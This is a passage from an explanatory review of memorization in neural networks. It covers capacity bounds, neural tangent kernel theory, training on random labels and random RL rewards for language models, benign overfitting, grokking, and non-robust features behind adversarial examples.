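Later constructions use far fewer weights by packing many labels into each one. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, also project the inputs onto a line, but stretch it so that the inputs lie at least 2 apart and each has a different whole-number part. They sort the inputs and divide them into blocks. In each block, they write the whole-number parts in binary and join the digits into one long number, then do the same for the labels. With two classes, the labels 1, 0, 1, 1 would become the binary number 1011, which is 11. Given an input, the network finds its block, unpacks the digits, locates the matching whole number and returns the corresponding label.

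If the number of input dimensions stays fixed and the inputs are not too close together, a network can fit N examples when width² × depth² grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. A narrow, deep network then needs only about √N parameters, a rate that Vardi and colleagues had already reached in 2022. Yang and Yang show that a range of wider and shallower networks also work, and prove that in some cases the required size cannot grow more slowly with N. But if the smallest distance between inputs can shrink exponentially with N, the required number of parameters is again proportional to N.

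These results are compatible with the bits-per-parameter measurements, which suggest that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, because the results rely on much more precise weights. N random two-class labels carry N bits, so √N parameters have to hold about √N bits each. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) confirms that a network built on Vardi and colleagues' construction can require weights of about that length. For 50,000 labels, that is about 224 bits per parameter, ignoring constants and logarithms, while an ordinary parameter has 32 bits or fewer. At any fixed precision, the counting argument from the previous section applies, so capacity grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters. The same applies to transformers, for which Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough.

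There is less theory about convolutional networks such as Inception. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) knew of only one earlier theoretical result on how much convolutional networks can memorize. They studied networks whose output stays the same when the image is shifted and pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Such a network cannot fit every labelling, because it always gives shifted copies of an image the same label.

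One bound on the required network size depends on how the two classes are arranged, and not directly on the number of images. The method covers each class with balls, which can be large where the other class is far away but must be small where it is near. If a few large balls cover everything, a small network can fit the data. Random labels are a bad case for this method because they often put similar images in opposite classes. Most balls could then hold only one image, so the bound would again grow with the number of images.

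### Why gradient descent finds a fit

Gradient descent doesn't solve the equations above or pack labels into binary digits. It could in principle get stuck, because a network's loss surface is not a simple bowl, but mathematicians can show that it doesn't get stuck when the network is very wide.

A gradient step that corrects the prediction for one image also changes the predictions for others, because they share the same weights. The size of the effect on another image depends on how similarly the two predictions respond to changes in the weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity. Each image has a list of how much its prediction would change per unit change in each weight, and the kernel's value for two images is the dot product of their lists. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only a tiny distance, so the kernel stays almost the same throughout training.

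Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this to predict how fast a network fits a given set of labels. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and they trained only that layer's weights, using squared error as the loss. They scaled every input to length 1. If c is the cosine of the angle between inputs i and j, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is

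Hᵢⱼ = c (π − arccos c) / 2π

This is 0.5 for an input paired with itself and 0 for two perpendicular inputs. Now let e be the list of errors, one for each training example, where an error is the label minus the prediction. The network's first predictions are close to zero, so e starts out almost equal to the list of labels. Each step with learning rate η changes it as follows:

new e = old e − η H × (old e)

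An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the training set that multiplying by H only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. After t steps, the part along eigenvector i has shrunk to (1 − ηλᵢ)^t of its original size.

All the eigenvalues are positive as long as no two inputs point in the same or opposite directions. With a small enough learning rate, every part of the error then shrinks towards zero whatever the labels are, though the labels affect how long this takes. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019) illustrates this with 50 random points in 50 dimensions, each labelled with a random number between −1 and 1. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons fitted these labels exponentially fast for all six sizes of starting weights tested.

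### Real labels, random labels and random pixels

Two training examples are enough to show why some labels take longer. Suppose first that the inputs are similar, with a cosine of 0.9. One eigenvector stands for equal errors on both and has an eigenvalue of 0.885. The other stands for opposite errors and has an eigenvalue of 0.115. If the inputs are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error falls to 1% of its starting value after the following number of steps:

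| Inputs | Labels | Eigenvalue | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar (cosine 0.9) | Same | 0.885 | 50 |
| Similar (cosine 0.9) | Opposite | 0.115 | 400 |
| Perpendicular | Same or opposite | 0.5 | 90 |

When two similar inputs have the same label, correcting the network's output on one also improves its output on the other. When they have opposite labels, each correction undoes most of the previous one, and the network has to use the small difference between the inputs to tell them apart.

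Real labels resemble the first row, because similar photographs often show the same kind of object. Arora and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for two classes of CIFAR and two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For MNIST, they reported that the eigenvalues fell off quickly. The real labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while the random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. CIFAR gave similar results. An even spread is expected because, for random labels of +1 and −1, the squared component along every eigenvector averages exactly 1. A large part of the random labels therefore lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where the error shrinks slowly. The network took longest to fit labels that the researchers placed entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

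The third row is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the loss started falling sooner on random pixels than on randomly labelled photographs. Two independent noise images with 3,072 values each, centred on zero, are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Correcting the network's output for one hardly changes its output for the other, so giving them opposite labels adds little training time. Among photographs, random labels often require the network to learn different outputs for similar images, as in the second row. This argument is about training speed in very wide networks, so it is compatible with Attri and Guth's finding that random pixels required wider networks than random labels did.

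Labels that take longer to fit also require the weights to move further. Arora and colleagues showed that the total distance is at most about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), where y is the list of labels. In terms of eigenvectors, yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of each squared component of the labels divided by its eigenvalue. For the two similar inputs, the distance is 1.5 if the labels agree and 4.2 if they differ. The same quantity appears in a bound on the error on new data:

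error on new data ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + a term that shrinks as n grows

Unlike the bounds that failed on random labels, this bound depends on the labels, so its value can differ between real and random ones. When the researchers replaced a growing share of the real labels with random ones, the bound's first term and the test error rose roughly together. They tested only two classes at a time, using a network with one hidden layer.

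### Limits for networks of ordinary width

Arora and colleagues' proof that the error follows this formula requires on the order of n⁷ hidden neurons for n training examples. That is about 780 billion neurons for 50 examples, even without the other factors in their condition. This requirement is surely stricter than necessary, because 10,000 neurons were enough to fit 50 random labels quickly in the experiment described above.

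Other proofs show that much smaller networks can be trained to fit their data. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) proves this for networks with only a constant factor more parameters than examples. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) extends the kernel approach to deep networks where the number of parameters between the last two hidden layers roughly equals the number of examples, and proves that gradient descent reaches a fit from suitably chosen starting weights. These results bring the theory close to the size of the networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10, which had at least 24 parameters per image.

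The prediction about speed depends more heavily on the kernel staying fixed, and tests at practical widths have contradicted that assumption. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's gradients change when its weights move away from their starting values. A theoretical guarantee of fast training requires a measure of this change to be at most 0.5. A network with one hidden layer exceeded this limit even at a width of ten million, with only 16 training points. The measure was many orders of magnitude too large for a WideResNet, a common type of image network, trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, and it grew with more data. The guarantee concerns natural gradient descent, a different training method, so the result doesn't refute the claim that networks fit real labels sooner. But it means the fixed-kernel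 formula isn't reliable for predicting the exact speed.

The way the loss falls on random labels is another reason for doubt. According to the formula, each part of the error shrinks by a fixed percentage at every step, so the total loss should fall fastest at the beginning. But Inception's loss on random labels took a while to start falling. Zhang and colleagues trained with small batches and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. These differences from the theory could explain some of the delay. A kernel that changes during training could also cause it.

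The fixed-kernel theory also leaves out feature learning. In this theory, a trained network still uses the random features it started with, whether the labels were real or random. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nothing happening inside such a network during training affects how its predictions develop, and concludes that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning." Zhao notes that a theorem of this kind may explain why very wide networks fit their training data without explaining how they learn features. Whether a real network behaves like one with a fixed kernel depends partly on the scale of its starting weights, according to *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026). Some physicists and mathematicians are working on corrections for finite width. For example, *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman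 Diagrams* (2025) calculates how changes in the kernel contribute to training, in powers of one divided by the width.

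## What do networks learn from random labels, and do they learn real data the same way?

A network that reaches perfect accuracy on randomly labelled images must have stored the labels. But training changes the weights in every layer, and some of those changes might also help with other images. Researchers can test this by training the network on a second set of images and comparing it with a network that starts from random weights and trains on the same set. If the first round of training only stored labels, the network that went through it should have no advantage.

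### Training on random labels first

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran this test with VGG16, a deep convolutional network. They trained it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 others with either real labels or new random ones.

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower the usual loss by making its scores more extreme, so its weights tend to grow. Larger weights can change how fast the network learns afterwards, even if they contain nothing useful. To rule out this explanation, the researchers scaled the weights back to their original overall size before the second stage.

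Training on random labels first sped up later training on both real and random labels in some settings. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, it slowed later training down. Speed-ups were common and slowdowns were rare across a large set of experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But in both VGG16 examples, the pre-trained network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than a network trained from scratch.

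### How the first layer comes to match the images

The speed-up comes partly from the first layer, whose weights learn the principal components of the images. These are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the data vary along them. In a small patch of a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the first component is roughly the patch's overall brightness. Maennel and colleagues proved that after training on random labels, the first-layer weights have the same principal components as the inputs.

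The proof relies on symmetry, which is easiest to see with two-dimensional inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and come from bell curves centred on zero, with x₁ varying more than x₂. The principal components are then the two axes. If we flip the sign of x₂ in every training input and leave the labels alone, the new training set is exactly as likely as the original, because the bell curve is symmetric and the labels don't depend on the inputs. This step would fail with real labels, because the flip might turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of another.

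Next, we flip the sign of w₂ in every first-layer neuron at the start of training. The flipped starting weights are also as likely as the originals, because the weights are drawn at random with all directions equally likely. A neuron's sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ stays the same when both w₂ and x₂ change sign, so the flipped network makes the same predictions on the flipped data as the original network does on the original data. It therefore has the same loss and takes the same gradient steps, except that its steps in w₂ have the opposite sign.

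So training is as likely to end with first-layer weights (w₁, −w₂) as with (w₁, w₂). The products w₁w₂ and −w₁w₂ cancel, so w₁w₂ averages to zero. The two weights are then uncorrelated, and the axes are principal components of the weights too. The argument works for any number of dimensions, any learning rate and any number of classes.

Symmetry determines the directions but not how much the weights vary along each one. In the experiments, the weights varied more along directions in which the data varied more, up to a point, beyond which they varied less. The researchers suggested, without proving it, that directions with more variation in the data get larger gradients, but that training limits any direction that would dominate the others.

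Photographs don't follow a bell curve, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Still, the first-layer filters of a small convolutional network stayed closely aligned with CIFAR-10 patches throughout training, with both real and random labels. This is probably because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels reveals little about what the whole image shows, so even real labels are almost random at that scale.

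To check that alignment causes the speed-up, Maennel and colleagues drew new first-layer filters at random from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the trained filters. A small network with these filters learned about as fast as one with the trained filters. They then computed starting weights for three convolutional layers from the images, without labels, using an assumed amount of variation along each component. After 100 training steps on real labels, this network had a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% for a network with an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

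A network can therefore learn about its inputs even when the labels carry no information about them. Changing the images during training can strengthen this effect. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on random labels with altered copies of each image, such as crops. Training made the networks' inner activations better at separating the real classes. All copies of an image share its random label, so the labels do carry useful information about which pictures are versions of the same photograph. Maennel and colleagues left out altered copies for this reason.

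### Why later layers can slow the next task

In the VGG16 example that learned more slowly, Maennel and colleagues found that far fewer neurons responded to new images after the first stage. The drop was largest in the later layers and happened as soon as the second stage began. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative for every image, the gradient for its weights is zero, so the neuron stops learning. This leaves the network with fewer working neurons for the second task.

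This makes the later layers the likely cause of the slowdown. If so, a wider network should slow down less, because it has more spare neurons. Maennel and colleagues compared small convolutional networks with 64, 128 and 1,024 neurons in the layer before the output, and found that extra width reduced the slowdown.

### Language models trained with random rewards

Some language models have also improved after training on random feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of answers to each maths problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. A common method called GRPO then gives every answer a score:

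score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the program that scores answers with a coin toss. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points with random scores and by 29.1 points with correct scores.

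A network can memorize random labels because each image keeps the same label on every pass. It can't memorize random rewards this way, because a new coin toss decides the reward for each new answer. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from what the model already contains, the prompts, or the training procedure.

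Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, far more often than the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers included code. Making the original model start each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which did not use code well, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

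Researchers disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a model's existing habit. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

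Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. That calculation doesn't settle the question, because a small bias can add up over many steps while larger random effects cancel out. They have more direct evidence: accuracy often rose when they turned clipping off. Without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training collapsed.

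Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Suppose n of 16 answers are correct. Before the division by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those n answers a total score of n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 if half are correct. With random rewards, the total varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 when 8 answers are correct and 0.66 when 14 are. This smaller variation helps to explain why training is more stable for strong models, but not why they improve, because the average signal is zero for every model.

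Contamination is another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none. When Wu and colleagues trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers.

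Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains on problems they had generated themselves. They trained OLMo-2-7B further from many checkpoints of its original training. When they started from the end of the first phase, which used mostly web text, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. When they started from shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully chosen data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5% to 40.3%. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

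Mao and colleagues also trained these two versions of the model on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so that number can't explain the difference. In another test, they replaced every maths question with random tokens. With the instruction to solve a maths problem still in place, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

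The gains are real in some models, but they are unreliable and depend on what the model learned earlier and what the prompt asks for. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, describes the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

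### Are some real examples easier than others?

Networks can learn something useful from noise, but this doesn't show whether they store real data the way they store random labels. If a network stored real examples one by one, none should be much easier to fit than another. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained an MLP for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

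Even if all the examples were equally hard, the counts would differ by chance. With an error rate of 50%, nearly all the counts would lie between 35 and 65. When the researchers replaced the digits with random inputs, the spread was about what chance would produce. The counts for real digits varied much more, and the network got many of the digits right in almost every run or wrong in almost every run. The easy ones presumably share simple patterns that the network learns early.

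Random labels on real digits gave a smaller spread than real labels, but still a larger one than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the network found some shared patterns there too. This could happen, for example, when similar digits get the same random label.

They also measured how strongly each training example influenced the loss later in training, using a very small network and 1,000 digits. A few examples had a large influence when the data was real, but nearly all of them did when it was random, as one would expect if the network has to store each random example separately.

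Training time gave a similar result. Arpit and colleagues replaced some of the training images with noise and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding more data increased this number much more when many of the images were noise than when all were real. A new photograph or digit mostly repeats patterns the network has already seen, whereas each noise image adds something new to store. But Attri and Guth found that larger sets of randomly labelled photographs needed fewer passes. They used convolutional networks and stopped at 95% accuracy, so the effect of dataset size probably depends on the set-up. The differences between easy and hard examples are better evidence that networks treat real data differently.

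### Patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit and colleagues tracked how complicated a network's predictions become during training. They called an image a critical sample if a change of at most r to each pixel could alter the predicted class, and defined

critical sample ratio = number of critical samples / number of images

They set r to 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the changes were small enough to count as adversarial perturbations. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes, which suggests intricate boundaries. The ratio rose during training and then levelled off, and it was higher for networks trained on noise than for networks trained on real data.

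The clearest evidence that networks learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions comes from training on data in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. As the network then fitted the random labels, this accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose sharply.

Some training methods hinder the second step more than the first. Arpit and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with real or random labels, using several methods against overfitting at many strengths. Dropout, the most effective single method, could greatly reduce training accuracy on random labels while barely changing how accurately networks trained on real labels classified held-out images. Combining it with training on adversarially perturbed images worked even better. Zhang and colleagues found that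 Inception V3 fitted most of the random ImageNet labels despite dropout. The two results are compatible because dropout slows memorization, and how much a network has memorized when training ends also depends on the strength of the dropout and how long training lasts.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) explains why the loss takes a while to start falling on random labels. Early in training, similar images with different labels produce gradients that mostly cancel out. After several passes through the data, the network begins to give images with the same random label similar activations in its middle layers, even if the images look nothing alike. Their gradients then point the same way, and the network fits the labels quickly. As they expected, Gu and Tresp found small gradients at first and large ones once the fit began. Their explanation requires the network's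 features to change during training, which the fixed-kernel theory rules out.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Gu and Tresp also asked whether separately trained networks learn similar functions. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with real labels and four with random ones. Each group had two VGG11 networks with different starting weights, a larger VGG13, and a ResNet32, which has a different design. All eight reached 100% training accuracy.

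To compare two networks, they adjusted the input of an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 until the generated picture strongly activated one class of the first network. They then showed the picture to the second network and measured how much its predictions differed from the first network's. They repeated the search from 100 starting points for each of the ten classes and averaged the result over the classes.

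The networks trained on real labels responded almost identically, whatever their size or design. Those trained on random labels responded very differently from one another, even when only their starting weights differed. The more labels the researchers randomized, the less alike the networks became. Gu and Tresp concluded that networks all learn in the same way but memorize in different ways.

Generalization alone explains part of this result, because two networks that classify most new ships correctly must agree about most of them. For networks trained on random labels, new images have no correct answer, so their predictions are by-products of how they stored the training set. The comparison also covers only the networks' outputs, and two networks could give the same answers while using different features.

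### Human labelling errors are not random

Ordinary datasets contain some wrong labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested whether these errors act like a smaller amount of the noise in a random-label experiment. They paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three people labelled each image, and each of the three resulting sets of labels was wrong for about 18% of the images. They also made a harder set by using a wrong label for every image that had received at least one, which raised the error rate to 40.21%. For comparison, they generated artificial errors that confused the same classes equally often but affected randomly chosen images.

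A network trained in the standard way reached 77.69% test accuracy with the harder set of human labels, 9 points lower than with the artificial errors. The network also memorized the human errors more easily. People tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images, such as a truck that looks like a car, so their errors partly follow the content of the image. A network can learn to label such trucks as cars, and it will then make the same mistake on new images.

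Some apparent errors may not be errors. In a similar set of human labels for CIFAR-100, workers sometimes chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, while the official label was "flatfish".

Wei, Zhu and colleagues counted an image as memorized if the network gave any class a probability above 95%. This test can't distinguish a stored label from one the network would have predicted anyway. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what the network would have predicted if it hadn't been trained on that image.

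### When fitting a rare example helps

Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure that makes this comparison. As *Memorization in deep learning* explains, it compares networks trained with and without a particular example:

memorization of example i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities are averages over the randomness of training. Suppose a network always classifies its training images correctly. It might classify a typical photograph of a ship correctly 99% of the time even without training on it, which gives that photograph a score of 0.01. An image with a random label from ten classes scores about 0.9, because a network that hadn't trained on it would match the label only a tenth of the time. Measuring the score directly takes a lot of computation, since it requires retraining the network many times without each example.

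Mislabelled images can get high scores, but so can correctly labelled images that are unusual, such as the only photograph of a hydrofoil among thousands of ordinary ships. Feldman argued that fitting such examples can improve generalization, because new data will contain similar rare cases.

Fitting examples that appear only once could improve a network's accuracy on new images. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rare types of image, each making up one in 50,000 of all images, so that together they account for 2%. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of these types will appear exactly once. By fitting the single example of each, a network has a chance of classifying new images of those types correctly. Otherwise it may misclassify them, and they make up about 0.74% of all new images. But one example isn't enough to distinguish a rare type from a labelling error, so a network that fits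 the useful exceptions will also fit some errors.

Feldman's measure therefore also counts fits that help on new examples, which the definition of memorization used so far excludes. His argument gives a reason why a network that generalizes well might still need to store individual examples. The reason is stronger when the data contain many rare types and new cases closely resemble the stored ones. If every rare image were unique, storing one would not help the network with any other image.

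### When fitting noise does little harm

A perfect fit to wrong labels can sometimes be nearly harmless, which statisticians call benign overfitting. In linear regression, we can calculate the harm exactly. Take 100 training examples, each with D inputs drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1. Let the labels be pure noise, also with variance 1, so that the best prediction is always zero. With D below 100, least squares finds the weights that fit best. With D above 100, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest one. Fitting the noise then adds the following average squared error on new examples:

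D / (99 − D) for D below 99, and 100 / (D − 101) for D above 101

| Inputs per example (D) | Fit to the 100 noisy labels | Added error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Partial | 0.11 |
| 50 | Partial | 1.02 |
| 90 | Partial | 10 |
| 110 | Perfect | 11.1 |
| 200 | Perfect | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | Perfect | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | Perfect | 0.01 |

The error is highest when the number of weights is close to the number of examples. At that point there is hardly any choice of solution, and the one that fits needs very large weights. When there are many more weights than examples, the solution with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over thousands of directions, and a new example has little in common with any of them. If the labels also contain a real pattern, the total error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again as the model grows, which is called double descent.

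Extra inputs do not always help. If a real pattern were spread evenly over all 10,000 inputs, the smallest solution would recover only about 1% of it from 100 examples. Overfitting is benign when the pattern lies along a few directions in which the data vary a lot, and there are many directions in which they vary less to absorb the noise.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. When Arpit and colleagues mixed noise images into MNIST, the network needed more neurons to reach its best accuracy on held-out digits. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real digits, which resembles the right-hand side of the double-descent curve. They found the same relationship with noise images on CIFAR-10, but not with random labels.

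Fitting wrong labels can also lower test accuracy considerably, as it did for Inception. On the harder set of human labels, standard training reached 77.69%, while the best method that Wei, Zhu and colleagues tested for handling wrong labels reached 92.68%. Most of this 15-point gap probably comes from not fitting the wrong labels, but not all of it, since the method was also about 2 points better on clean labels.

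### From random labels to ordinary training

The random-label experiments show that ordinary networks could have memorized their training data. Knowing how long memorizing would have taken helps us judge whether they did. Song and Ye measured this for small transformers that learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained each network on half of all possible divisions and tested it on the rest. They also trained networks of the same size on random labels that contained as much information as the training answers would if those answers followed no rule.

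For several primes, the smallest networks that got nearly all the answers right had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to store the training answers, so gradient descent had found a more compact solution than a list of those answers. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity to store the list, but they still generalized as soon as they fitted the training data.

Beyond a certain size, the networks fitted the training answers first and generalized only later, a delay known as grokking. The size at which this began was related to, but did not exactly match, the size at which fitting random labels became faster than learning division. Larger networks memorize faster because the data take up a smaller share of their capacity. Song and Ye's fitted curve gives about 37 passes to memorize data that fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for data that fill half.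 Whether a network memorizes therefore depends both on its capacity and on whether gradient descent finds a general rule sooner.

Division is simpler than photographs because it has one exact rule and no mislabelled examples. An image classifier can learn a pattern that covers most ships and memorize the occasional hydrofoil, so we have to check for memorization example by example. Training on random labels can't show which real examples a network memorizes, because it removes the patterns the network could have learned instead.

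Networks trained on random labels are a useful comparison when interpreting the features of ordinary networks. In Maennel and colleagues' experiments, the first-layer filters lined up with the principal components of the images whether the labels were real or random. Orderly filters in the first layer of a trained classifier therefore show that the network has adapted to photographs, but not that it has learned anything about ships or frogs.

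## Can a pattern predict well and mean nothing to people?

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and belongs to one of two classes, +1 and −1. Each pixel's value is drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The sign of a single pixel then predicts the label about 51% of the time. The average of all the pixels has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 0.01 because the independent variations mostly cancel out. Zero is therefore three standard deviations from the expected average, and the sign of the average predicts the label 99.9% of the time.

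Shifting every pixel by 0.06 against the label lowers the expected average of a class +1 image from 0.03 to −0.03, so the same rule is wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift works because all 10,000 changes are in the same direction. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.06 at random, the average would typically change by only 0.0006, and hardly any predictions would change.

A person would have little chance of seeing this pattern. If the sign of the shift varied from pixel to pixel in a fixed arrangement, the shift would look like faint static, but a weighted average would predict the label equally well. A computer can still learn the pattern from 50,000 training images, which are enough to estimate each pixel's mean to within about 0.0045. The pattern will also hold for new images from the same source, so a network can use it without memorizing anything.

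### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets contain patterns like this one, and that adversarial perturbations can work by reversing them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the following average is above zero:

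usefulness = average of y · f(x)

To test robustness, they let an adversary change each input by any δ from a fixed set of allowed perturbations, and take the worst case:

robust usefulness = average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative. Suppose the images above also contain a visible outline, with a value of +1 or −1 that agrees with the label 95% of the time. If the adversary can change any value by up to 0.06, the features compare as follows:

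| Feature | Accuracy alone | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 51% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all pixels | 99.9% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Visible outline | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the pixel average over the outline. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the allowed perturbations. If each pixel could change by at most 0.02, the average would keep a usefulness of 0.32 and count as robust. The definition doesn't mention people, and human perception matters only because researchers choose perturbations too small for people to notice.

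### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then built a training set in which non-robust features matched the labels and visible features did not. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class, searched for a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network predict that class, and gave the perturbed image the target class as its label. An image labeled "frog" might still look like an airplane. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the total length of each perturbation was at most 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

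In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was the next class in the list, so the target for every airplane was "automobile" and the target for every automobile was "bird". They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine groups of animals.

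| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for permuted targets is more striking because the features a person can see in those training images are paired with the wrong class. A network that relied on visible features would label new airplanes as automobiles and get almost every test image wrong. The trained network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class in the list.

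The researchers repeated this with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. Training on perturbed images discourages such a network from using non-robust features. This time, the new network assigned only 5.8% of test images to their true class and 65.5% to the next class.

The opening example shows how a network can learn the right rule from labels that look wrong. If we shift every image by 0.06 per pixel against its label and then swap the labels, the outline matches the new label only 5% of the time, but the pixel average matches it 99.9% of the time. A network that learns to use the average has learned the original rule, and it will classify new, unperturbed images correctly.

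Overfitting can't explain these results, because networks trained on random labels scored only about 10% on new photographs. To a person, the two kinds of training set look equally mislabelled. The networks behind these results also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, scoring 44% with permuted targets and 55% with random targets.

In a published comment on the paper, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was just copying the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the method also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying weights. It may be copying features, which is their own explanation. Copied features would help on new photographs only if they predicted the classes there.

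Shared features could also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the permuted images. The designs that learned more from these images were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

### Could visible features have leaked in?

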